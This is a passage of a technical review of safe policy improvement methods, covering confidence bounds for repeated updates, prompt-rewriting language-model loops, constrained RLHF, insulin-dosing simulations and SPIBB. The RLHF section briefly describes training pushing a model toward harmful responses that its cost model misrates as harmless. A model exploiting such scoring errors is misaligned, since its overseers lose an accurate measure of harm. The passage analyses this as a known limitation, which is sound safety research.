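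Those figures come from a variant, Daedalus2, that never discards its test data. Old test episodes influenced which policies the algorithm ran, and therefore which episodes it used to find later candidates, so those candidates are not independent of the old test data. With the truncated inequality, the strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues recommended this variant anyway because they considered the bias small and the extra test data valuable.

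Each round of Daedalus has a probability of at most δ of accepting a bad policy. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of accepting at least one over k rounds by min{1, 2δ}. After a reader, Dohyun P. Kim, pointed out the mistake, Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. This matches the bound given earlier for repeated runs. With δ = 0.05, it is 60 per cent after 12 rounds and reaches 100 per cent after 20, when it no longer guarantees anything. If the rounds were independent, the bound after 12 would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 per cent, but they share search data, and Thomas left open whether this lower bound still holds.

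A designer can limit the total risk by giving each round a smaller share of it than the last. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) does this for AI systems that modify themselves, using shares whose sum never exceeds the user's limit. One schedule, chosen here for illustration, gives round k a risk of δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 0.05, the first round gets 0.025 and the twelfth 0.00032, and the total stays below 0.05 however many rounds there are. By the twelfth round, the margin is about twice as wide as for a single test at 0.05, so confirming the same gain takes about four times as many episodes.

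### Losses that accumulate

When a policy is updated repeatedly, Daedalus normally compares each candidate with the original policy. Comparing it with the latest policy instead can be a weaker test when there are several outcomes to protect, even though it may seem stricter.

A clinic that tracks several outcomes will usually have to tolerate small losses on some of them, because noise alone makes some estimates fall. Suppose it accepts an update only if the average outcome improves and the share of days with a low rises by at most 1 percentage point. If the share starts at 5 per cent and the clinic compares each update with the previous policy, the share could reach 15 per cent after ten updates, even though each one passed. If the clinic always compares with the original policy, the share cannot exceed 6 per cent, apart from errors in the estimates.

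Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove this in general in *TAME*. They study language-model systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts (the instructions the model works from) and must do well on several categories of task. Each accepted rewrite can lower performance on a category by up to the tolerance η. If each rewrite is compared only with the latest version, k rewrites can lower performance by kη. Comparing with the original version limits the loss over the whole run to η plus twice the largest estimation error. Comparing with the best level each category has reached puts the same limit on the loss from that level.

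Their simulations had six categories, a tolerance of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 300 decisions in each run. With 100 test items per category and strong conflict between categories, at least one category fell more than 0.2 below its starting level in 20 to 58 per cent of runs when candidates were checked against the latest version. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of runs when the standard was the original version or the best level.

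Hamm and Zhang also ran the loop with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems. In 13 of 30 runs without a check on each category, the score in at least one category fell more than 0.2 below its starting value. In one run, one rewrite of the prompt raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.61 while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. None of these losses was visible in the final prompt's scores, so evaluating only that prompt would have missed them. In a clinic, patients would have received the worse treatment in the meantime.

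No such losses occurred in 30 runs that used the original version or the best level as the standard, or in the 15 runs that used the latest version. Those 15 runs accepted only about four rewrites each, too few for small losses to build up, so the evidence for accumulation comes from the proof and the simulations. Protection also reduced the gains. The average score rose by 0.37 when the original version was the standard and by 0.44 when the only rule was to keep whatever scored better.

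The strict guarantees need far more data. With 100 items per category, the simulated system accepted only one rewrite in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items, moderate conflict and the original version as the standard, it achieved 86 per cent of the gain possible with perfect measurements.

Reusing the test set saves data. Hamm and Zhang prove that this is safe if the margin is widened and the search uses nothing from the test set except whether each candidate passed. With six outcomes, twelve decisions and at most three accepted updates, their formula makes the margin 37 per cent wider than if every decision had a fresh test set of the same size. Daedalus2 does not meet the condition on the search, because it also uses the test returns to decide which policy to run next.

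### Keeping the current treatment for uncertain patients

Mixing moves a candidate policy towards the current one in every state, even where the evidence for a change is strong. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the current treatment only for patients whose best treatment is unclear.

The method handles a single choice between two treatments. It first finds the policy with the highest estimated value, then all the policies whose estimates are too close to that value to rule them out as the best. It pairs each of these with the top policy to make a new policy that gives the treatment the two agree on and abstains where they disagree. It then uses a second part of the data to choose the best of these abstaining policies. For this comparison, abstaining is assigned the average value of the two treatments plus a small bonus, so a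 larger bonus leads to more abstention.

To get a safe policy, Sawarni and colleagues replace every abstention with the current treatment. They repeat the procedure with several bonuses to get a short list of candidates, then test the candidates on held-out data, dividing δ among them. The method returns the passing candidate with the smallest bonus.

A patient whose treatment stays the same adds no noise to the estimated gain. If one policy changes every patient's treatment, but only a quarter benefit, by an average of 0.12, and the rest do equally well on either treatment, the overall gain is 0.03. A second policy that changes treatment only for that quarter has the same gain but about half the standard deviation, so the test needs about a quarter as many patients.

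Sawarni and colleagues compared the abstaining method with two versions of the 2015 algorithm and with a simple alternative that picks the policy with the highest estimate and tests it on held-out data. They used simulated patients with five characteristics, two of which determined which treatment was better. With 1,000 patients or more, the abstaining method found an improvement most often and achieved the largest average gain. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, it returned a policy worse than the current one at most 5 per cent of the time, as intended.

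With 500 patients or fewer, the simple alternative did better, which is surprising because the method was designed to be cautious about uncertain cases. Two explanations are plausible. With little data, many policies are close to the best, so the method may abstain for almost every patient and gain little. The method also divided δ among five candidates, which doubles the data needed to confirm a given gain.

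The method does not yet cover doses that can take any value, or sequences of decisions such as a day of insulin boluses. Its confidence bound relies on a normal approximation, so it is quasi-Seldonian in the terms of the 2019 framework.

### Weakening a policy instead of rejecting it

The split-and-test design either accepts a candidate or rejects it. Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, instead moves the candidate towards a policy already known to be safe until the estimated risk is acceptable. The constrained policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

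min(candidate's probability, β × safe policy's probability)

where β limits how much the candidate can favour an action relative to the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy gives 12 units on 20 per cent of days and 10 units on the rest, and the candidate gives 12 units on 90 per cent of days. With β = 0.125, the constrained policy is identical to the safe one. With β = 0.5 it gives 12 units on half the days, with β = 2 on 80 per cent, and with β = 4.5 or more it is identical to the candidate.

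The algorithm starts with a small β and increases it as long as the estimated risk stays within the user's limit. It estimates the risk by reweighting past cases, as in importance sampling, and adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to stand for the next, unseen case. If all the weights were equal, 4 violations in 99 past cases would count as 5 in 100. As β grows, the constrained policy differs more from the policies that produced the data, and the imaginary case can receive more weight, which makes the estimate more cautious.

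The method uses the same data to determine β and to support the guarantee, so it needs no separate test set. But it controls the risk only on average, not with probability 1 − δ, and the average can slightly exceed the limit if β is sensitive to individual records. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a limit of 5 per cent, the average risk is guaranteed to be at most 5 per cent plus 0.95 × ε, where ε is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. If ε is 2 per cent, this bound is 6.9 per cent. The proof also assumes exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

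In one set of experiments, a program chose which data to collect next to predict robot movements, aircraft noise or healthcare use. An artificial rule made some choices unacceptable, and the method kept the rate of these choices at the intended 20 per cent. In some cases the predictions were better than without the constraint. In another set, a small language model designed sequences for a problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its designs were soon infeasible. With moderate control, fewer designs were infeasible and the best results were slightly better.

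"Moderate" in that experiment meant allowing more than 60 per cent of designs to be infeasible. That may be acceptable when a failed design wastes only a laboratory test, but no clinic could accept such a rate of harm. Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method for filtering answers to medical questions, though not for choosing treatments. It removed doubtful statements and kept the share of false ones within the chosen limit.

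The method suits a clinic whose current policy already meets its risk limit and which prefers a partial improvement to none. If the current policy exceeds the limit, the guarantee does not apply because there is no safe policy to start from.

### Fine-tuning language models under a limit on harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses the split-and-test design to train language models. The model is the policy, a user's prompt is the state and the model's response is the action. People compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The researchers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. The constraint is that the average cost must not exceed a threshold.

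The search trains the language model to maximise the helpfulness score while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the cost below the threshold. This estimate is the average cost, plus four times the t-test margin for the current batch of responses, plus twice the margin expected in the safety test. The trained model then responds to held-out prompts, and the algorithm returns it only if the upper confidence bound on its average cost is low enough.

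The test is much easier than in medicine. The researchers can let an untried model respond to thousands of prompts and score the responses without showing them to any user, so they need no importance weights.

The researchers ran 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and δ = 0.1. None returned an unsafe model. With 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate is below 9.5 per cent, just under the permitted 10. All 30 candidates passed the test, so the experiment provides more evidence about the pessimistic search than about the test's ability to catch a harmful model.

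They also compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the estimated average cost but has no confidence bound or safety test. Both methods produced a safe model at the three loosest of five thresholds, but only the new method did at the two strictest. The researchers ran each comparison only once. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's responses more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. It rated them less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

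The guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which may not be true if some users look for ways around the model's safeguards. It also covers only harm as measured by the cost model. Training pushes the language model towards responses that the cost model rates as harmless, including harmful ones that it rates wrongly. The safety test uses the same cost model, so testing on more held-out prompts would not reveal these errors.

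## Insulin dosing: an experiment in full

The insulin simulation in the 2019 paper shows a complete method for safe policy improvement, from collecting data to choosing the final policy, using amounts of data that one patient could supply. Thomas and colleagues meant it as an illustration, and they write that it "should not be misinterpreted as a proposal" to treat diabetes with their algorithm as it stands.

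### The patient and the candidates

The experiments used version 3.2 of the type 1 diabetes metabolic simulator (T1DMS), which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing of treatments. It includes ten simulated adults, and the main experiment used the one labelled adult#003. Each simulated day has three meals of random sizes at random times. The basal insulin stays constant, and the bolus calculator from the first section determines the dose before each meal.

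The current policy, described in the first section, draws a pair of CR and CF values at random each day. An imaginary physician sets the limits (CR from 8.5 to 11, CF from 10 to 15), and every pair within them is equally likely. The policy's expected return is −0.1116. CR matters more than CF, which makes little difference when CR is near its best value of about 10.

The algorithm chooses among 27 smaller ranges, or boxes, rather than looking for the best single pair. Each box covers a quarter of the original range. One could be CR from 9.75 to 11 with CF from 12.5 to 15. An automatic procedure generated the boxes in various shapes. Each box is a candidate policy that draws the day's settings from that box. A physician can easily understand such a recommendation, and it always stays within the limits the physician set.

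### Why a few weeks of data can be enough

Each day has a single importance weight, because the policy draws its settings only once a day. A candidate is four times as likely as the current policy to draw any given pair inside its box, and never draws a pair outside it. A day therefore has a weight of 4 if its pair is inside the box and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary importance sampling divides by the total number of days, so the estimate depends on how many of them fall in the box. In a 75-day record, about 19 do on average. Suppose every day in the box has a return of −0.10, so the correct estimate is also −0.10. If 25 days fall in the box, the estimate is instead 25 × 4 × (−0.10) / 75 = −0.133, and if only 12 do, it is −0.064.

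Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, remove this error with the estimate

(c / k) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

where c is the probability that a day falls in the box and k is the number of days that did. With c = 1/4 and weights of 4, this is simply the average return of the days in the box, so it is −0.10 in both cases. It is unbiased provided that at least one day falls in the box.

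Weighted importance sampling gives the same result here because all the non-zero weights are equal. It would be biased for policies that favour some settings within the box, and Hoeffding's inequality would not apply. Hoeffding's inequality can be used with Thomas and Brunskill's estimator, which typically halves the margin for a box covering a quarter of the range.

They tested the new estimator on the same simulated adult and range, with 30 days of data at a time. The variance of ordinary importance sampling rose to nearly 0.06, or a standard deviation of about 0.24, which is four times the gap in expected return between the best and worst settings in the range. The new estimator did much better for policies confined to a narrow range of CR.

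Judging a candidate from 75 days of data is therefore like averaging about 19 days on which the patient used that candidate. In the earlier ten-step example, getting 19 matching episodes would take more than 19,000 recorded episodes.

Thomas and colleagues further reduced the noise in their estimates with a control variate, which uses a model's predictions much as a doubly robust estimator does. The model was another version of T1DMS that responded similarly to adult#003. The settings that worked best in this model would have caused frequent low blood sugar, so the team could not have relied on it to choose the doses, but its predictions were good enough to make the estimates less noisy.

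### Testing all the candidates at once

The constraint uses a harm score, the part of the return that penalises readings below 108 mg/dL. The score is zero or negative, and a higher score means less harm. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It computes an upper confidence bound on the current policy's expected harm score from all the recorded days.
2. For each candidate, it computes a lower bound on the expected harm score from the days in that candidate's box.
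3. It keeps the candidates whose lower bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound.
4. It returns the remaining candidate with the highest estimated return, or NSF if none remains.

There are 28 bounds, one for the current policy and 27 for the candidates, so each gets a risk of δ/28, or about 0.0018. As with the short lists in the previous section, the algorithm can then use every day of data for both testing and choosing.

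For a candidate with 19 days in its box, the smaller risk raises the factor in the t-test from 1.73 to 3.35. An invented example shows how a candidate can still pass. Suppose the harm score averages −0.045 over all 75 days, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The upper bound for the current policy is

−0.045 + 3.01 × 0.06 / √75 = −0.024

If a cautious candidate's 19 days average −0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.01, its lower bound is

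−0.015 − 3.35 × 0.01 / √19 = −0.023

and it passes. If its standard deviation were also 0.06, the lower bound would be −0.061 and it would fail. A policy that nearly eliminates lows has a harm score close to zero almost every day, so its scores vary little. This probably explains how candidates could pass with so few days of data.

### Results for adult#003

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each length of record, from 5 to 365 days in steps of five. For comparison, they ran the standard unconstrained algorithm on the same candidates with the same estimator. They then simulated the returned policies for 500 days each to measure their real effects.

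The paper's text does not state how often the standard algorithm increased lows when records were short, but the axis of its graph ends at 40 per cent. With records of about 75 days, the rate fell to 5 per cent or less. The constrained algorithm did not return a policy that increased lows at any record length. Since each length had 200 trials without a failure, the true failure rate at any one length is below 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, compared with the permitted 5 per cent.

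The control variate was part of the reason the algorithm never returned a harmful policy. Without it, the algorithm sometimes did, though in far fewer than 5 per cent of trials. To get the same benefit from a control variate, a clinic would need a model that resembles its patient.

The constrained algorithm began returning policies with about one month of data and returned them frequently from about 75 days. The supplement reports that it always returned one given "5 months of data (roughly 180 days)", although 180 days is closer to six months. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues had reported that the algorithm needed more data in the same design, returning policies frequently only from 100 to 150 days. The 75-day figure is therefore only a rough guide, even for this one simulated patient.

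Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee had little downside, because the constrained algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the time the standard one became safe. The timing also means that the constraint improved safety mostly in the first two or three months, by leaving the current policy in place. After that, the standard algorithm would have been almost as safe for this patient, but a clinic with a single record could not have known this.

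The possible improvement was small. The best settings in the range have an expected return of about −0.10, so no policy could gain much more than 0.01. A gain of 0.01 is roughly the penalty for six minutes a day at 200 mg/dL. Whenever the constrained algorithm changed the policy, the time at or below 70 mg/dL fell from about 15 minutes a day, and average glucose rose slightly from 111.6 mg/dL.

### How much high blood sugar increased

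The time at or above 180 mg/dL also increased, but the published percentages look like mislabelled fractions. The supplement gives the starting value as 0.0583 per cent of the day, and its graph is labelled from 0.0565 to 0.0585 per cent. If these are fractions, the patient started with high blood sugar for 5.83 per cent of the day, or 84 minutes.

The expected return makes this very unlikely. Each minute at or above 180 has a penalty of at least 72² / 3246 = 1.60, so 5.83 per cent of the day would account for at least 0.093 of the total penalty of 0.1116. The 1 per cent of the day at or below 70 would add at least 0.009. That would leave less than 0.01 for the other 93 per cent of the day, so glucose would have to stay within about 6 mg/dL of the target for most of that time, which is hardly possible with three meals a day.

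The printed percentages are therefore probably right. The patient began with about 50 seconds of high blood sugar a day, and the labels on the graph span less than two seconds. That time did increase, but by too little to matter to a patient.

### Other constraints, ranges and patients

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other constraints, running 32 trials for each. The first constraint was on the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL. The algorithm needed more data than before, probably because readings below 70 are much rarer than readings below 108, so each day provides less information.

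The second constraint, which did not allow the time at or above 180 to increase, led to NSF in every trial. If the increase would have been only a second or two a day, this constraint ruled out a trade that most patients would gladly accept. According to the 2017 preprint, the algorithm could easily use a fixed limit instead of comparing with the current policy. A limit of 1 per cent of the day, for example, would allow such a trade.

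The third constraint required the expected return not to fall. The standard algorithm sometimes violated it, while the constrained algorithm changed the policy only when the return would increase.

The small number of trials weakens this evidence. Even if an algorithm has no failures in 32 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 8.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. These results are consistent with the promised limit of 5 per cent but cannot confirm it on their own.

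Thomas and colleagues also gave adult#003 a worse starting range, with CR from 20 to 30 and CF from 5 to 10. In the middle of this range, a 60-gram meal gets 2.4 units of insulin, compared with 6 at the near-optimal CR of 10. A reading of 158 gets a correction of 6.7 units, compared with 4 at a CF of 12.5. The patient therefore gets too little insulin for meals and too much for high readings, which is probably why this range caused both highs and lows. The algorithm needed little data to find policies that reduced both, and it never increased lows in 32 trials.

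The last test applied each of the four constraints to each of the simulator's ten adults, with 32 trials per combination. Every adult had the original range of settings, which suited some of them poorly. The constrained algorithm's failure rate was well below 5 per cent in every case, while the standard algorithm often violated the constraints.

When highs were not allowed to increase, the algorithm usually returned NSF. According to a footnote in the supplement, no policy could raise the return for eight of the ten adults without increasing time spent "hypoglycemic". That word is almost certainly a slip for "hyperglycemic", because the footnote refers to the results for the constraint on highs.

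### A later version in an open simulator

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for a library of Seldonian algorithms, tests a similar method in simglucose, an open-source approximation of the 2008 version of the simulator. For many of simglucose's virtual patients, glucose reached impossible values within hours at all reasonable settings, so the tutorial uses adult#008, whose glucose was less volatile.

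In this version, the algorithm uses half of the data to search for the best position for a square box with a third of the original range's area, rather than choosing from a fixed list of candidates. It then tests that box on the other half. The developers first let the algorithm choose the box's size and shape too, but it overfitted by shrinking the box until only a few days fell inside. Penalising small boxes did not fully solve the problem.

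In 100 trials for each length of record, the algorithm began to return policies with about 15 days of data, but it needed about 1,000 days to return one in every trial. None of its policies violated the constraint. An unconstrained version still produced violations with up to 100 days of data.

A reliable answer may have taken much longer because the data were divided, the patient was different or the reward penalised deep lows far more steeply. The test was easier than the 2019 experiment in one respect. The 2019 algorithm had to estimate the current policy's harm score from the patient's own record, whereas here the developers estimated it from 5,000 simulated days, almost 14 years' worth, and gave it to the algorithm as a fixed threshold.

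### What limits the main result

The main experiment's starting point makes the algorithm look more useful than it was. The midpoint of the physician's range is CR 9.75 and CF 12.5, almost the same as the pair that Thomas and colleagues call near-optimal. A physician who used the midpoint every day, without any algorithm, would probably have had better results than the daily draw. So part of the improvement came from removing variation that was there only to let the algorithm learn. Thomas and colleagues rightly reply that a patient whose settings are already good doesn't need them adjusted. The worse starting range provides better evidence because its midpoint is far from the best settings.

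The objective and the constraint were also unusually well aligned. Whenever the standard algorithm lowered the expected return, it also increased lows, and whenever the constrained algorithm changed the policy, both measures improved. A constraint on the return alone, as in the 2015 method, might have protected this patient about as well. The same is true of the Toolkit's version, where lows account for almost nine-tenths of the current policy's penalty. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about patients for whom a higher return would mean more lows, the situation a separate constraint is meant for.

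The harm score allows some questionable trades. A minute at 90 mg/dL is harmless, yet it receives a ninth of the penalty of a minute at 54. A policy could therefore add an hour at 54 and still satisfy the constraint if it also moved more than nine hours from 90 up to the target of 108. This did not happen in the experiment, but the guarantee does not rule it out. Counting only readings at or below 70 would come closer to what clinicians mean by hypoglycaemia, but the wait for a new policy would be longer.

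The method is quasi-Seldonian because it relies on the t-test, which can badly understate the risk of rare harms, as in the earlier example of severe lows. Such lows are even easier to miss with only 19 days in a box than with 30. Hoeffding's inequality would avoid this problem, but even if the harm score could only range from −1 to 0, the margin for 19 days would be 0.41, which is too large for any candidate to pass. The simulations had no failures, which is reassuring about these simulated adults, but a patient with rarer and deeper lows could be a harder case.

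More realistic treatment policies would also need more data. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a clinical version might adjust the target glucose and the basal rate as well as CR and CF. A box that covers half the range of each of two settings contains a quarter of the days. With four settings, it would contain a sixteenth, which is fewer than five days out of 75. The patient would need about 300 days to get 19 in the box. Adding candidates would require much less extra data. Testing 270 boxes of the original size instead of 27 would widen the margins by only about a fifth, and about 50% more data would offset that.

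Thomas and colleagues also want further simulations before any clinical use, ones that include physical activity and model the delay between an injection and the measured change in glucose more accurately. They expect a clinical calculator to account for insulin still active from earlier doses, which theirs does not. The diabetes testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks this insulin and penalises a bolus taken while more than 3.5 units are still active.

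## Departing from current practice only where data suffice

The insulin algorithm accepts or rejects a whole policy, but a treatment record usually supports some changes much better than others, because clinicians give a few treatments often and the rest rarely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) addresses this with SPIBB, a method that checks separately for each action in each state whether there is enough data to change how often the action is taken. SPIBB copies the baseline where the record has too few cases and optimises the rest. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling. The abstaining method described earlier does something similar for a single choice between two treatments, but SPIBB handles sequences of decisions.

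### Counting, copying and optimising

The user supplies the record, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold N. The algorithm then takes five steps:

1. It counts how often each action occurs in each state, and marks every state-action pair below the threshold as uncertain.
2. It builds a model from the record. The probability of each next state is the share of recorded cases that led there, and the reward is the recorded average.
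3. Starting from the baseline, it uses the model to estimate the return of each action in each state if the current policy makes all later decisions.
4. In each state, it gives every uncertain action its baseline probability, and gives all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated return.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

An invented state with three possible vasopressor doses shows the effect of step 4. For simplicity, this is the patient's last treatment decision, so an action's value is the share of patients who survive. The threshold is 20.

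| Dose | Cases | Survivors | Baseline probability | Policy with the highest estimate | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 84 (60%) | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Low | 50 | 33 (66%) | 25% | 0% | 95% |
| High | 10 | 8 (80%) | 5% | 100% | 5% |

An algorithm without safeguards would give everyone the high dose based on ten cases. If that dose saves only 50 per cent of patients, survival would fall from the baseline's 61 per cent to 50 per cent.

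SPIBB keeps the high dose at 5 per cent of patients and moves everyone else to the low dose. If the estimates for the other two options are right, survival rises by 4.2 percentage points whatever the effect of the high dose, because SPIBB's policy and current practice give that dose equally often.

However, meeting the threshold does not make a difference statistically significant. The low dose appears 6 points better than no drug, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB would still change the treatment of 70 per cent of these patients, based on a difference that could easily be due to chance.

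A relaxed version of SPIBB can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. If only three of the ten patients had survived the high dose, the relaxed version would stop giving it, while the strict version would keep its probability at 5 per cent. Laroche and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the strict version.

### The set of admissible models

The guarantee depends on a set of admissible models, which contains every model that is close enough to the estimated one to be plausible. For each state-action pair, the absolute differences between a model's next-state probabilities and the estimated ones may add up to at most e. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true environment if

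e = √( (2/n) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) )

where n is the number of recorded cases of the pair, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The factor SA allows for errors in every pair, and 2^S is the number of different groups of next states whose total probability could be misestimated.

The robust methods described earlier maximise the worst return over a set of admissible models, which can mean rejecting good policies. Suppose the set contains two models. The baseline earns 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while a new policy earns 0.6 and 0.3. The new policy is better by 0.1 in both, but its worst return of 0.3 is below the 0.5 that the baseline may be earning.

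In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) compare each candidate policy with the baseline within every model in a set, and choose the policy whose smallest improvement is largest. The baseline's improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the chosen policy's smallest improvement is at least zero. If the true environment is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the baseline. However, they also proved that this optimisation problem is NP-hard.

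SPIBB has the easier goal of maximising the return in the estimated model alone, while requiring that the policy fall short of the baseline by at most a margin ζ (zeta) in every admissible model. Copying the baseline for uncertain state-action pairs is a simple way to meet this requirement, but it may not produce the best policy that meets it.

### Eight million visits

If every state-action pair were well recorded, no copying would be necessary. Laroche and colleagues derive from the 2016 paper how many visits each pair would then need:

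N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)

where V is the largest possible return in absolute value and γ the discount factor. For a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million. The 100 pairs would need at least 820 million visits in total. At 14 decisions per patient, that is nearly 59 million patients, even if clinicians gave every treatment equally often.

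SPIBB needs enough visits only for the pairs whose probabilities it may change. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

4V / (1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain

The square root is the error e for a pair with N visits. Model errors build up over a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, here 20, and affect the estimates for both the new policy and the baseline. The last term is the improvement that the estimated model predicts.

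This bound has a larger constant than the first formula, so without a predicted gain, a margin of 0.1 takes about 33 million visits per pair. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that they could halve the bound on the loss, which would bring the number back to about 8 million.

They treat the threshold as a setting to tune and use values of about 5 to 20 in their experiments. With N = 20 in the small problem, the formula limits the loss to 128 minus the estimated gain. Since returns lie between −1 and 1, no policy could lose more than 2, so this limit guarantees nothing. The good results are evidence that copying the baseline is a useful precaution, but the theorem does not explain them.

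### Tightening the bound

The 2^S term makes the required count grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove this term by treating each step as a series of yes-or-no questions. For a patient who can improve, stay the same or get worse, the first question is whether the patient improves. If not, the second is whether the patient stays the same. Each answer needs only one probability. The change affects only the proof, so the algorithm and its data stay the same.

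The logarithm becomes ln(8S²A²/δ), which grows very slowly with the number of states. In the small problem, the number of visits SPIBB requires falls from 33 million to 18 million. A second bound, based on the exact distribution of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, reduces it to about 13 million.

The reduction is greater for larger models. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, and the other settings unchanged, the requirement falls from about 680 million visits per pair to 32 million. The AI Clinician's data contain about 13 visits per pair. Wienhöft and colleagues themselves call the numbers infeasible in practice.

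They also tested how the tighter bounds affect a tuned threshold. They picked a threshold for ordinary SPIBB, computed the loss it allows, and found the smaller threshold that allows the same loss under the new bounds. On a grid problem, SPIBB with the smallest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data.

### Longer sequences of decisions

SPIBB's data needs grow much more slowly with episode length than importance sampling's do. In the earlier ten-step example, only about one recorded episode in a thousand matched the new policy. With 20 steps, it would be about one in a million, and with 40 steps, about one in a trillion.

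In SPIBB's bound, the loss grows in proportion to the planning horizon if V stays fixed, so keeping the same margin when the horizon doubles requires four times as many visits. If rewards arrive at every step, V may double too, and the requirement then rises to 16 times as many. This growth is still far slower than exponential, but the bound already requires millions of visits at the start, so the slower growth means little for short episodes.

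Unlike importance sampling, SPIBB also assumes that the problem is a Markov decision process. If the recorded states mix mild and severe cases, more data will not remove the bias described earlier.

### A comparison on a small grid

Laroche and colleagues compared the methods on a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips. The baseline has an expected return of 0.4, and the best policy 0.6. For each record size, they generated 100,000 records, ran every method on each, and computed the true return of the resulting policies. They reported the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent.

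The comparison methods were an algorithm with no safeguard, high-confidence policy improvement (the split-and-test method of Thomas and colleagues), a robust method that maximises the worst-case return, and RaMDP, which subtracts κ/√n from the reward for an action with n recorded cases.

| Method | Average of all runs | Worst 1 per cent of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Above the baseline but far from the best policy | Very poor, sometimes even with large records |
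| High-confidence policy improvement | Cautious with small records, slightly better than no safeguard with larger ones | Nearly safe |
| Robust method | Worse than no safeguard | Too low to appear on the graph |
| RaMDP | Among the best | Below the baseline with small records |
| Strict SPIBB | Close behind the best | Safe, except slightly below the baseline with ten episodes and a low threshold |
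| Relaxed SPIBB | Among the best | Above the baseline |

The unsafeguarded algorithm did badly even with large records because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. The robust method learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and never tried to reach the goal. RaMDP did the same with κ at 0.004 or more, and behaved like the unsafeguarded algorithm at 0.002 or less. It worked well only at about 0.003, a value nobody could have known in advance.

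High-confidence policy improvement performed best with δ = 0.9, and the main comparison uses that value. This setting permits the method to return a policy worse than the baseline up to 90 per cent of the time, which is too weak a guarantee to ensure safety. At δ = 0.05, the method would have kept the baseline more often. The comparison therefore shows how well the methods work when someone tunes them with knowledge of the true returns, but not which one gives a better policy for the same guarantee.

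SPIBB was less useful when the baseline was poor. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, RaMDP and the algorithm without safeguards did best with a poor baseline, even in their worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Medicine is probably closer to the second case, since clinicians' usual treatments are seldom close to random.

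Doses and measurements often vary continuously, so exact states rarely repeat. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a score for how many similar situations the record contained, and used a neural network to estimate returns. Over 300 runs, policies learned with the ordinary version of the network performed worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version improved average performance with a threshold of 1 or more, and performance in the worst 10 per cent of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. The guarantee does not cover these approximate counts.

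### Applying it to clinicians' decisions

If doctors chose the treatments, a hospital has to estimate the baseline's probabilities, as with importance sampling. The simplest estimate is the share of recorded cases in which doctors chose each treatment, such as 10 in 200 for the high dose above. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 proof by Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes that SPIBB's bounds can be adapted to an estimated baseline.

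If doctors gave the high dose to 5 per cent of patients in the same recorded state, a policy that copied this probability would choose patients for the high dose at random. The doctors probably chose those patients for reasons that were not recorded. A hospital would do better to leave such cases to the doctor, although the proof does not cover choices that depend on unrecorded information.

SPIBB can change a policy only in states with at least two well-recorded actions, because it moves probability only among those actions. In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark described earlier, an average of about three of the 25 treatments per state have enough data to estimate their effects. A hospital could therefore list the states where the new policy differs from current practice and ask clinicians to review each change.

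If the clinicians reject some of the changes, the hospital can restore the baseline in those states and keep the rest. The bound still holds because it covers every policy that copies the baseline for uncertain pairs. The hospital only has to recompute the estimated gain, but a policy edited after a split-and-test check would need a new test.

### Soft constraints and a failed proof

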